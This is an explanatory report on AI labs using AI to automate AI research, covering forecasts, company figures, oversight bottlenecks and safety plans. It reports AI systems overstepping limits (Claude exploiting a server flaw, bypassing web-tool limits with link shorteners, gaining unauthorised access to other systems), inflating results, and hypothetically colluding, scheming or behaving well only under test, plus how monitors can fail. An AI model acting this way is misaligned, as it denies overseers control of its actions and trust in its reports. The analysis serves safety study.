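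AI research is also the use that needs the fewest people's agreement. The developer needs only its own staff and chips, whereas testing a new drug would require patients, doctors and a regulator's approval, and putting the AI to work in a bank would require the bank's agreement.

The law may be less permissive than this suggests. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and found that most define "deploy" loosely enough to cover use inside the company. A developer that assumes no rule applies until it releases the model could be wrong.

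Finally, the gains build on each other. A better AI researcher helps the developer build an even better one, while a new drug does not help it find the next drug much faster. The leading company can therefore use its lead to get further ahead, which gives its rivals a reason to use their own AI for AI research as soon as they can.

#### Keeping the best model inside

The same reasoning gives the developer a motive to hold the model back from customers. Rivals can rent a released model and use it in their own research, and a release shows them how far the developer has got. Stix and colleagues expect companies close to AGI to release less, and think some of the most advanced systems may never leave the company that built them.

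They had only limited evidence for this in 2025. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and finished a voice generator called Voice Engine more than a year before making it public. But OpenAI used some of that time for safety work, so a long gap does not prove that a company was hiding a model from its rivals. Safe Superintelligence is a clearer case, because it says that a safe superintelligence will be its only product, which implies that it will keep every earlier model to itself.

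Most developers can't afford to do that. A company that owes its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars for chips has to keep selling something. It could sell an older or smaller model and keep the best one for its researchers, and customers might not notice for months.

### The story of OpenBrain

The most detailed public forecast of this process is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and trains its models above all to be good at AI research.

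The scenario measures AI's contribution with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means OpenBrain makes as much research progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier applies only to better methods, which account for about half of AI progress in the scenario. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate.

| Date in the scenario | Model | What it can do | Multiplier |
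|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Solves well-defined coding problems quickly, but needs careful management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly matches the best research engineers; chooses what to study better than a quarter of OpenBrain's scientists | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Writes code better than any person, and much faster | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | Does most of the research, with a few people still adding something | 10 |

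In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Its research goes only four times as fast, because programming was not the only thing limiting it. In June, research is ten times as fast, but overall progress is only about five times as fast as before, because it also depends on the supply of chips, which is not growing any faster.

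By then most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute. The best researchers wake up each morning to another week's worth of progress, and when they suggest an idea, the AI often replies that it tested the idea three weeks ago. Still, research would slow by half if they all left.

OpenBrain sells Agent-1 but keeps Agent-2 internal, partly because the model is dangerous and partly because the company wants to concentrate on research. China, its main rival, still steals Agent-2's weights in February 2027. In July, after American competitors release their own models, OpenBrain starts selling a smaller, cheaper version of Agent-3.

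#### How the dates have moved

When AI 2027 was published, its authors' median dates for an AI that could out-program the best engineers ranged from 2028 to 2030, and they never treated 2027 as a firm prediction. They also thought the events of 2027 might happen up to five times more slowly or more quickly than in the story.

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that events were running somewhat behind the scenario and that the group's estimate was now around 2030. In 2026 the group moved its dates earlier, and Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

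The original schedule looks fairly good so far on one measure. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026, mostly because of AI. If better methods supply half of progress, as in the scenario, doubling the overall pace requires a multiplier of three on that half. Anthropic's multiplier would be somewhat below three, since AI was not the only cause. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from two to three around January 2027. However, METR noted that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had more than one plausible interpretation, so the match could easily be luck.

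### What companies do now

Anthropic and OpenAI both say openly that they use AI to build AI. In the TIME article *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, Perrigo (2026) points out that these companies warn of the dangers of self-improving AI while they work to create it.

#### Anthropic

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic divides its work into engineering and research. It finds that in both, Claude can usually work out how to reach a clear goal set by a person, but people are still much better at choosing the goal.

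One example from engineering shows why staff hand over so much work. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of software error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Without Claude, nobody would have done the work, so the fixes were useful but did not save Anthropic four years of research.

In September Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its overall model development work in August 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). Leading a task means doing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. In about 90% of the work, Claude did at least large parts under close direction, but it did none of the work completely on its own.

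IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method behind the figure. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 groups at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy rated the AI's involvement on a six-step scale, from none to full autonomy.

Claude was therefore rating its own contribution, and might have rated it too highly. The figure also doesn't show how important each task was. A company could give AI a quarter of its tasks and still have people do the few that determine whether the next model works. The change since February, when Claude led less than 1% of the work, is more informative, provided that Anthropic rated both months in the same way.

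Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor figures like these. It would also like other developers to publish their own.

#### OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", meeting the deadline it had set itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can do clearly specified research work under a person's direction, including some jobs that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

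According to OpenAI figures reported by 龙 in *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展*, a Chinese business news report, the company's AI agents spent less time on research than its people did until June 2026. By mid-August, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth.

These figures measure effort, so an agent that runs all night and produces nothing useful still adds to the 3.1. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with them. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but the company had more computing power by then, so AI agents weren't the only cause. Decisions about what to study, or whether to continue a project, made up only a small part of what the agents did.

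#### Disagreement about the name

Some companies use "recursive self-improvement" for any case where AI helps to improve AI, and others only for AI that does this with no human help. In ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says that a modest version has been going on for years, because researchers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. He thinks efforts to have AI improve AI have brought small gains but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, thinks the companies are now much closer to such leaps and says the project may be "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

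Outsiders depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. If a developer that has regularly reported its automation figures suddenly stops, the figures may have become sensitive. A series of steep, unexplained price cuts could also be a sign that research has sped up, because better methods let a developer provide the same quality of AI with less computing power. However, the company could instead be trying to win customers from a rival.

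### A simple model of the feedback

The argument for runaway progress uses only a little mathematics. Its unit of progress is a year's worth at the pace before AI helped much.

1. At the start, research runs at v times the old pace. If v is 2, the developer makes two years' worth of old-pace progress in each calendar year.
2. Progress makes the AI better at research, so the pace rises. Suppose it doubles every time the developer makes another D years' worth of progress. After P years' worth, the pace is v × 2^(P/D).
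3. The faster the pace, the less time each further bit of progress takes. A small amount of progress dP takes dP / (v × 2^(P/D)) calendar years.
4. Adding up these times for all future progress gives a finite total, D / (v ln 2), where ln 2 is about 0.693. In the model, the pace grows without limit by that date.

With v = 2 and D = 1, the total is 1 / (2 × 0.693), or about 0.72 years (8.7 months). The table shows the breakdown.

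| Pace, compared with the old one | Progress made, in years at the old pace | Calendar months taken |
|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 4 | 1 | 4.3 |
| From 4 to 8 | 1 | 2.2 |
| From 8 to 16 | 1 | 1.1 |
| From 16 to 32 | 1 | 0.5 |
| All later doublings | No limit | 0.5 in total |

In this model, the time left always equals the time the latest doubling took. For example, the pace takes 4.3 months to go from two to four, and 4.3 months remain after that. A developer whose pace doubled over the past year because of this feedback would have one year left.

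Nothing real speeds up without limit, so the infinite result only means that some assumption must fail before the date arrives. The model can't show when that will happen or how capable the AI will be by then.

#### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra comes to a similar date from METR's findings. If Anthropic's researchers now need about a month for work that used to take them a year, better models should shorten that time further. Cotra thinks this is a reasonable default expectation and that extrapolating naively leads to superintelligence within a year. That is much sooner than *AI 2027* and most outside researchers had projected. Cotra calls METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years.

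The weak point is the assumption that the pace is still rising. METR's finding that the pace roughly doubled fits a steady rise, but it also fits a pace that reached twice its earlier level in late 2025 and stayed there. In the second case, Anthropic made two years' worth of progress in a year without the pace doubling again. D would then have to be more than 2, and the formula would give at least 1.4 years.

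Cotra's partial answer is that as the easy discoveries run out, AI has to help more and more to hold the pace at two, so a steady pace would still mean the AI was becoming more useful. But it would also mean that harder problems were cancelling out the extra help, and the runaway result depends on this not happening.

### How chips and harder problems change the result

Suppose staff on a 12-month research project spend nine months thinking and writing code, and three waiting for experiments to run. AI that makes the staff's part ten times as fast cuts the project to 3.9 months, about a threefold speedup. Even if AI made the staff's part instantaneous, the project would still take three months, so research couldn't go more than four times as fast unless the developer got more chips or found ways to learn more from each experiment.

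This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole. At Anthropic, Claude already writes code faster than people can review it, so review has become a bottleneck. Staff also have far more ideas for new projects than the company can pursue. OpenAI expects similar bottlenecks. As AI takes over the easier tasks, the ones hardest to automate may take up more of its researchers' time, and computing power may matter more once other obstacles are gone.

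Estimates differ widely on how much the limits matter. Redwood Research thinks researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double overall progress, and it reads the AI Futures Project's model as giving a figure of about eight. Cotra's estimate is about ten, after several months at the faster pace. Anthropic thought doubling progress would take roughly ten times the speed-up it had observed, and Redwood Research puts that requirement at about 40. If five is right, the feedback may already be strong, but if 40 is right, it is weak, and even a very good AI researcher would not set off runaway progress soon.

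Harder problems can have just as large an effect. In the simple model, every doubling of the pace takes the same amount of progress. The table again starts with v = 2 and D = 1, but now each doubling takes more progress than the one before.

| Progress needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Months taken by the first four doublings | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 4.3, 2.2, 1.1, 0.5 | Grows without limit after 8.7 months |
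| 1.5 times as much | 4.3, 3.2, 2.4, 1.8 | Grows without limit after about 17 months |
| Twice as much | 4.3, 4.3, 4.3, 4.3 | Doubles every 4.3 months, with no final date |
| Three times as much | 4.3, 6.5, 9.7, 14.6 | Keeps rising, but ever more slowly |

A developer could tell which row it is in by comparing how long successive doublings take. Anthropic has had at most one doubling so far, so it can't yet make that comparison. The first four months are also the same in all four rows, so a developer in the last row might make the same desperate decisions about its rivals as one in the first.

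A runaway could also be short. The AI Futures Project gives the example of research suddenly becoming 100 times as fast. If ordinary research would have used up the possible improvements in five to ten years, the faster research would use them up in 18 to 37 days, and progress would then slow down. For a developer with a two-month lead, that burst of progress could still be enough to leave every rival far behind.

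### What experiments show about AI researchers

The model also assumes that AI can take over the parts of research that people still do, above all choosing what to try. Researchers have tested this in several ways, and the results are mixed.

Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

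In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how things had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model from five months earlier. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. An AI like this is more useful for catching a researcher's mistakes than for replacing a researcher who is doing well.

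Claude does best when someone has set the goal in advance. In Anthropic's test of speeding up training code, Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach four times. Anthropic warns that the 52-fold result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code left, so it can't be used to predict how much faster a real training run could go.

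Work of this kind could still ease a chip shortage, because faster code lets a developer run more experiments on the same machines. If AI keeps finding such savings, the limit in the 12-month example will change.

People still have better judgement than AI models, including about which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. Anthropic treats its test of wrong turns as an early sign that models are catching up, but accepts that the evidence is narrow. It also says nobody knows whether today's training methods can produce an AI that chooses the right problems.

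AI also falls short on some everyday work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the organization tried six leading models on its own real tasks in November, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's combined benchmark index.

The test results are compatible. They suggest that AI is very good at working towards a score someone else has defined, but much worse at deciding what to work towards. Anthropic argues that the first skill matters more, because major new ideas in AI arrive years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, the feedback can become strong before AI has any original ideas. Epoch's result is still a reason for caution, because its tasks were ordinary work rather than major discoveries. But Epoch studies AI and does not build leading models, so its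 tasks may differ from a developer's.

### How people lose track of the work

A developer that hands its research to AI may have staff who no longer understand what they are building. In *AI 2027*, people need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one. If each day's work takes four days to check, then after a month people have checked about the first week's work, and the AI has built three more weeks of work on top of it.

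Something like this is beginning to happen. Anthropic now has Claude review every change to its code for mistakes. When the company tested this on old changes, it found that the review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. The review is worth having because people had missed those bugs, but it relies on AI to check AI and would have missed the other two thirds.

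There is also far more activity than people can watch. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August 2026, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. IT之家 reports that an automatic monitor blocked about one in every 47,000, which comes to more than 20,000. Other software flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for a closer look and sends the 50 or so most worrying ones to a person. This may be a sensible use of people's time, but it means the company's knowledge of what its agents do depends almost entirely on which records the software selects.

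One Anthropic employee described days when everything works and nothing they do seems to matter, and other days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A leader is in a worse position, because the employee at least works with the agents every day, while the leader reads summaries that AI may also have written. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 sometimes uses statistical tricks to make unimpressive results look exciting. A leader who relied on summaries like that could believe the next model was better or safer than it was.

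### How a misaligned AI could shape its successor

An AI that does research on AI has many ways to influence the next model. It writes the training code, produces examples for the new model to learn from, grades the new model's answers and reviews other agents' changes. If it has goals that nobody intended, it could use any of these tasks to pass those goals on, or it could leave a gap in the software that detects bad behaviour.

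Stix and colleagues call an AI that secretly pursues such goals "scheming", and treat its use in AI research as one of the two most worrying results of internal deployment. The other is that a few people could gain great power unnoticed. They point out that a model used inside a company might be able to change its own weights, training process or monitoring, or those of its successors, which is access no customer would get.

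Models used inside the company may also have weaker safeguards. Researchers commonly work with "helpful-only" models, which never refuse a request, and companies do not sell these because people could misuse them. A company also has a reason to test a model thoroughly before selling it, to protect its reputation. It has less reason to test or add safeguards to a model that only its own staff will use, especially if the safeguards make the model slower or less capable.

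Even an AI that isn't scheming could do this damage. Suppose a model slightly exaggerates its results, and the developer uses it to grade the next model's answers. It may give higher marks to answers that exaggerate in the same way, and the next model will then learn to exaggerate more. Anthropic warns that the rare misbehaviour in today's models could compound, becoming more frequent and less understood as models build their successors, until people lose control.

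Speed makes the problem worse. If each new generation of models has a 5% chance of picking up a serious flaw that nobody detects, the chance of this happening at least once in ten generations is about 40%. At six months per generation, the developer has five years to improve its tests and catch the problem, but if AI research runs away as in the simple model, all ten generations could arrive within a year.

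#### Whether automated research can also make AI safe

OpenAI says it is automating research partly for safety, because an automated researcher could also work on alignment. If AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else, the developer may be no worse off. That depends mainly on whether people can tell good safety research from bad. Much safety work has no clear score, unlike work on making training faster, and the experiments suggest that AI is best at problems that have one. Anthropic's agents did well on a safety problem after people had found a way to score it, so finding ways to score more safety problems may be one of the most useful things human researchers can do.

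Even enthusiasts are uneasy. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) about creating an "intellect we don't fully understand" and calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. OpenAI has also said that it should not necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement, but neither statement commits the company to a particular limit.

Stix and colleagues recommend that developers test models for scheming before using them internally, limit who can use the most capable ones and for what, and set up a board to oversee internal deployment. A developer could also bar its models from changing their own training and monitoring software unless a person has understood and approved the change. This rule would be simple to write, but it would slow the company's most important work, because human review is the slowest part of the process.

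A careful developer should accept that delay, but one with a rival two months behind will probably be tempted to let people approve changes they have only skimmed, and then to let AI approve the smaller ones. People may lose their role in the process without the developer ever deciding to remove them. At Anthropic, the share of model development that Claude led rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, and a person was still supervising all of that work, at least formally.

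## Finding out whether the AI can be trusted, and how long to wait

Before a developer lets its AI run most of its research, it has to decide how far to trust the AI. It can start at once and look for problems along the way, or hold the model back while staff test it and try to make it safer. The developer can wait only as long as its lead lasts, so it has to choose how much of that lead to use for checking and improving alignment.

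Nobody has a test that would settle whether such an AI is safe, so the developer will have to stop checking while still unsure.

### How long a lead lasts

Suppose a developer leads its nearest rival by an amount of progress that took six months before AI helped much with research. The developer stops making its AI more capable and moves everyone to safety work. The rival then catches up in six months if it still works at the old pace, or in three if its research now runs twice as fast.

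The developer could also slow down without stopping. The table assumes that both companies can move at twice the old pace, and that each company's progress is proportional to its effort.

| Share of effort moved to safety | Developer's pace, compared with the old one | Months until the rival catches up | Safety work done, in months of the whole company's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 3 | 3 |
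| Half | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| A quarter | 1.5 | 12 | 3 |
| A tenth | 1.8 | 30 | 3 |

The lead allows the same amount of safety work in every row. Spreading the work out gives the developer more calendar time, which helps with jobs that nobody can rush. Karnofsky's example is writing a secure operating system, which could take much longer than repairing particular security holes. But the developer's AI also becomes more capable during that time, so staff have to keep checking new, more powerful models.

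AI can speed up safety research too. If it makes the research twice as fast, three months of work produce what used to take six. At 1.2 times the speed they produce 3.6 months' worth, and at ten times, 30 months' worth. But people still have to check the results, and if that alone takes four months, the work won't fit into three however fast the AI is.

### Three plans for a developer in a hurry

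In Karnofsky's nearcast, the imaginary company Magma has at least six months. Two plans from January 2025 allow less time. Josh Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* is also about a developer called Magma, but this one is within a few months of the leading companies, and its only goal is to prevent a takeover by AI or by a small group of people. *What's the short timeline plan?*, by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, is about an imaginary company that expects AGI by 2027 and will not accept a delay of more than three months.

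All three describe what a careful developer should do rather than predict what a real one would do. Clymer and Hobbhahn wrote theirs informally, partly to get others to write better ones.

| | Karnofsky | Clymer | Hobbhahn |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Train the AI to be honest, easy to correct and easy to understand | Advance as fast as possible, and use most safety staff to prepare for later models | Protect the weights and keep the AI's reasoning readable |
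| Next | Search for situations in which it misbehaves, close security holes and run audits | Decide when to slow down, once AI has made AI software research about three times as fast | Monitor its reasoning and actions, and limit the harm it could do |
| Last | Have different AIs check one another and take over much of the alignment work | Hand research over to AI, pause together with rivals, or stop and let rivals overtake | Use the first AI researchers largely for safety research |

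Karnofsky's steps overlap more than the table suggests, since he wants testing and security work to go on throughout.

#### When to slow down

Clymer is worried about extreme risks but advises the developer to race ahead at first, because early models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe and rivals wouldn't slow down just because one company did. A developer with more capable AI can also do more relevant safety research, give more convincing demonstrations of danger, and attract more money and influence. These advantages shrink and the dangers grow as AI begins to speed up research, so the developer should probably slow down a lot at some later point.

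Clymer puts the change at the point where AI makes AI software research roughly three times as fast, and guesses that this would make overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. Clymer admits that the threshold is fairly arbitrary. METR estimates that in October 2026 AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. If that is right, a leading developer has already passed Clymer's threshold, beyond which racing ahead is no longer the safer choice.

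#### Getting safety research from the AI

All three plans depend on AI to do much of the safety research. Hobbhahn hopes AI could do 100 years of human safety research in less than one. Clymer gives the example of research going ten times as fast for eight months, which would produce more than six years' worth. Karnofsky describes a more gradual process in which the developer uses AI it already trusts to check a slightly more capable model, then uses that model to check the next.

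The developer wants the AI's help to find out whether AI is safe, and so needs some reason to trust the first AI it uses. Hobbhahn sets two minimum conditions. One is that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research must not be scheming, or staff must be able to detect its schemes or stop them from working. The other is that the weights must be secure enough to resist ordinary operations by leading states' hackers, roughly level 4 on RAND's scale.

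Clymer would let AI replace human researchers only if it were at least as trustworthy as they are, given the institutions that hold them accountable, and as good as they are at foreseeing the effects of its work. These conditions are sensible, but there is no agreed way to test them. Clymer expects that a developer that suddenly had powerful AI assistance would waste much of it, because so few people have thought hard about how to evaluate safety. Working out how to do this is therefore one of the most useful things a developer can do in the year before AGI.

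#### The weakest step in each plan

Karnofsky's plan is weakest where AIs check one another. If one AI accuses another of deception, a person has to decide which to believe, and may not understand the argument. The AIs might also collude. An AI asked to criticise a plan might notice that the plan would let AI take control from humans, but keep quiet because it expects whichever AIs end up in charge to reward it.

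Karnofsky would make collusion harder by giving the AIs different information, abilities and incentives. He also argues that even a small increase in the chance of catching deception could make it much less worthwhile. Eli Lifland and Charlotte Siegmann, who extended the nearcast soon after he published it, doubt that this is enough. Their objection is easier to follow with some invented numbers:

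1. An AI gains one point for a bad action that nobody notices and loses two if its supervisors catch it. If they catch half of such actions, the AI loses half a point on average, so it has reason to behave.
2. The supervisors believe they catch half, but really catch 5%. The AI now gains 0.85 points on average, so the penalty does not deter it.
3. To deter it, they would need a penalty of more than 19 points. But if they also mistake 5% of good actions for bad ones, a penalty that large means the AI loses by doing good work. Its best choice is to do nothing.

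The supervisors therefore need to know how much they miss, and they need to raise very few false alarms. A developer with three months may not have time to measure either rate.

Most of Clymer's plan covers the earlier, safer stage before AI has sped up research. It gives the least guidance for the stage after that, when guidance matters most. In that later stage, the plan says a developer should always choose a coordinated pause if one could work. Otherwise, a developer among the leaders should aim to automate research, and one about to fall decisively behind should stop and devote everything to safety. Clymer holds these last two rules only weakly.

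Hobbhahn's main defence depends on reading the AI's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. This helps only if the text gives the real reasons for what the model does. Hobbhahn thinks companies should be willing to pay twice as much to run their models, or five times as much for high-stakes work, to keep this text readable. But Hobbhahn acknowledges that a company that refuses to wait more than three months may refuse to pay for that too. If the reasoning became unreadable, the developer would have to fall back on control, which means assuming that the AI is scheming and restricting its work so that it can't do much harm.

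### Testing an AI that may recognise a test

An AI that wants power and knows it is being tested has good reason to behave well until the test is over. Karnofsky suggests several ways round this.

The developer can take a piece of the AI's work that passed the normal checks and spend 100 times the usual effort examining it. Even a few such audits would show how much the normal checks miss.

The developer can also create a method for looking inside the model and use it only for testing. If staff used the method in training to penalise the model whenever it seemed dishonest, the model might learn to hide its dishonesty from the method. Keeping the method out of training makes this less likely.

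A third idea is to tempt the AI with a virtual world that it could take over. The developer promises to spend $10 million running that world and then shut everything down, whatever the AI does. An AI that wants power can gain some by taking over, without penalty, so the developer may learn what it wants. But the AI might still behave well, hoping to help a later AI take over the real world. Lifland does not expect the method to work on very advanced AI.

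When a test finds a problem, Karnofsky advises against training the bad behaviour away and carrying on, even though that is the quickest response, because the problem shows that the developer's methods are not good enough. He says staff should look for a more basic improvement and warn other companies. That could take months, so a developer short of time has a reason not to look too hard for problems.

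### What happened in 2026

Tests in 2026 gave developers less reason to rely on monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the paper behind the report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of these changes were happening faster than AISI had expected.

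This is bad news for Hobbhahn's plan in particular. Developers of leading models would be less likely to notice if their models were scheming, though this doesn't mean that the models are. A developer that has tested its monitors on one model can't assume they will work as well on the next.

#### Anthropic's unintended actions

In tests, models also did things that nobody had intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or accessed data that required a fee or an access code. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found that the effects were minimal.

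In most cases, Claude could not finish a task as instructed and worked around the obstacle when it should have stopped, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report. Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring measures were in place. It thought clearer instructions might have prevented some failures, but real users give unclear instructions every day.

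The suspension shows that a leading developer will restrict its own testing after fairly minor incidents. It was probably a small burden for Anthropic, since it applied only to evaluations. But a company that tests its AI offline learns less about what the AI will do online, which is a drawback for safety.

#### How long it takes to find and fix a problem

More serious incidents show how slow the checking can be. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems three times during cybersecurity tests. It had found these cases by searching about 141,000 records of Claude's work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a fourth case, from January, which staff found only in August while collecting records for METR. The company then searched about 481 million records,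 using software to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found nothing else as serious.

The fourth incident therefore went unnoticed for about seven months. A developer with a three-month lead would have lost it before finding out.

In all four cases, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. An AI that mistakes the real world for a test might do real damage while doing what it thinks the test requires. This complicates Karnofsky's hope that an AI that has faced many artificial temptations might assume every chance to seize power is another test, and so leave it alone.

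AISI had an incident of its own, in which AI agents with internet access acted against real people during a cybersecurity test. It paused its riskiest tests, then tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and changed how it designed them. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI had reported the incident in August, so the pause probably lasted one to two months. A pause that long would use up between a third and two thirds of a developer's three-month lead. AISI also had help from Britain's cybersecurity agency and no competitor trying to overtake it.

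A developer can save some time by testing during training. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now appear during development, and Hobbhahn recommends testing unfinished versions of a model for the same reason. If staff find a problem halfway through training, they may not have to repeat the whole run.

### Problems that could use up the lead

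In July 2017, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long been pessimistic about alignment, published *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. It describes a hypothetical company that could have a self-improving AI within a year if it ignored safety, and lists problems that could force the company to redesign or retrain much of its AI. Each problem would probably delay the company by months.

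The table sorts the problems by whether a developer could see them coming. This sorting is a judgement and does not come from the list.

| Can the developer foresee it? | Problems |
|---|---|
| Yes, from how it designed the system | Staff can't attach alarms to the AI's reasoning, stop it from thinking about a dangerous subject, or track what it spends effort on. Its parts are so tangled that changing one breaks another. Outsiders can easily trick it into giving up secrets. |
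| In general, but not in detail | The AI's goals differ from the developer's. It asks people far too many questions, or far too few. It has human-like biases that make it unusable. Safety features prove hard to add. Staff decide that it should pursue goals in a quite different way. |
| Hardly at all | Learning more about one subject makes the AI worse at some task. Its parts fall out of balance as it becomes more capable. Staff find a flaw in one of its basic concepts just before they need to use it. The only practical repair is to let the AI rewrite itself faster than people can review. The planned use turns out to need something unsafe, such as detailed modelling of human psychology. |

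A developer a year away from AGI can deal with much of the first row by building in monitoring from the start and inviting outsiders to attack the system. For the second row, it can keep experienced staff free and prepare tests. For the third, it can do little except allow spare time.

Suppose each of the list's 17 problems has a 10% chance of occurring, independently of the others, and would cause a three-month delay. The developer then has an 83% chance of facing at least one, and the average total delay is about five months, compared with three months in the first example. Staff could shorten the delay by working on some of the problems at the same time, and AI could help.

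The list is weak evidence about which problems will occur. Its author later called it narrow and worried that readers would take it for a representative sample. Some of it also looks dated, since today's models are good at putting complicated questions into plain language. The author expects something worse than a series of separate faults. Staff might glimpse the AI's reasoning, see that it wants to kill everyone, and not know how to change that.

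According to the page, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two leading MIRI researchers, think that making the first AGI safe will add a lot of development time, so a careful developer needs a lead of more than a year. If they are right, a developer only a few months ahead can't solve the problem by using its lead well, and would need an agreement with its rivals.

### Forecasts of Magma's success

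Lifland and Siegmann estimated the chance that Magma would avoid an existential catastrophe caused by AI, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future. They assumed Magma was fairly careful and had at least six months. The ranges show how each forecaster's estimate might have changed after a few more months of thinking.

| | Lifland | Siegmann |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding catastrophe | 25% (10% to 50%) | 56% (42% to 78%) |
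| Effect of a twofold change in effort to reduce AI risk, relative to that chance | 3% (0.5% to 10%) | 0.4% (0.1% to 2%) |

The second row shows relative changes, so the absolute effects are smaller than they may look. Lifland and Siegmann each asked how much worse things would be if half the people working on AI risk, weighted by talent, disappeared, and used the answer as a rough guide to the effect of doubling the effort. For Lifland, a 3% relative change would move the 25% chance by about three quarters of a percentage point. For Siegmann, the change would be about a fifth of a point.

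Lifland expects the effect to be small because success depends mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be, which nobody can control. Siegmann thinks there are either far too few people working on the problem or far more than it needs, so doubling the number would rarely change the outcome. Even a change of less than one percentage point matters a great deal when failure could end humanity.

The estimates also concern the number of people, so they don't directly show what extra months would be worth. Lifland thinks effort in the final period could matter more than he first assumed.

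Siegmann's forecast depends heavily on AI assistance. She put the chance that Magma's AI would be aligned without months of special work at 10% to 60%. If it wasn't, she gave Magma a 50% to 90% chance of avoiding disaster with useful AI assistants and 10% without them. The midpoints of these ranges give an overall chance of avoiding disaster of about 80% with assistants and 42% without. If she is right, it is reasonable for the plans to rely on AI for safety research, but much of their chance of success depends on help that may not be available in time.

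Other forecasts vary just as widely. Karnofsky would distrust anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover in the nearcast below 10% or above 90%. Buck Shlegeris's *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it* (2023) gives a 10% to 20% chance of takeover if companies follow a plan of this kind and deploy transformative AI within ten years. These are all personal judgements, made before the forecasters saw how models behaved in 2026.

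### Whether waiting only helps a less careful rival

Many people in the industry argue against waiting because of inaction risk. A careless rival could use the time to overtake a careful developer, whose safety work might then go unused.

Another month of checking is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from the developer's own AI by more than it raises the risk from the rival's. Suppose the developer's AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe today, and that this chance halves with every two months of checking. Suppose also, as in Magma's calculation, that the rival's AI stops being a danger once the developer has deployed its own.

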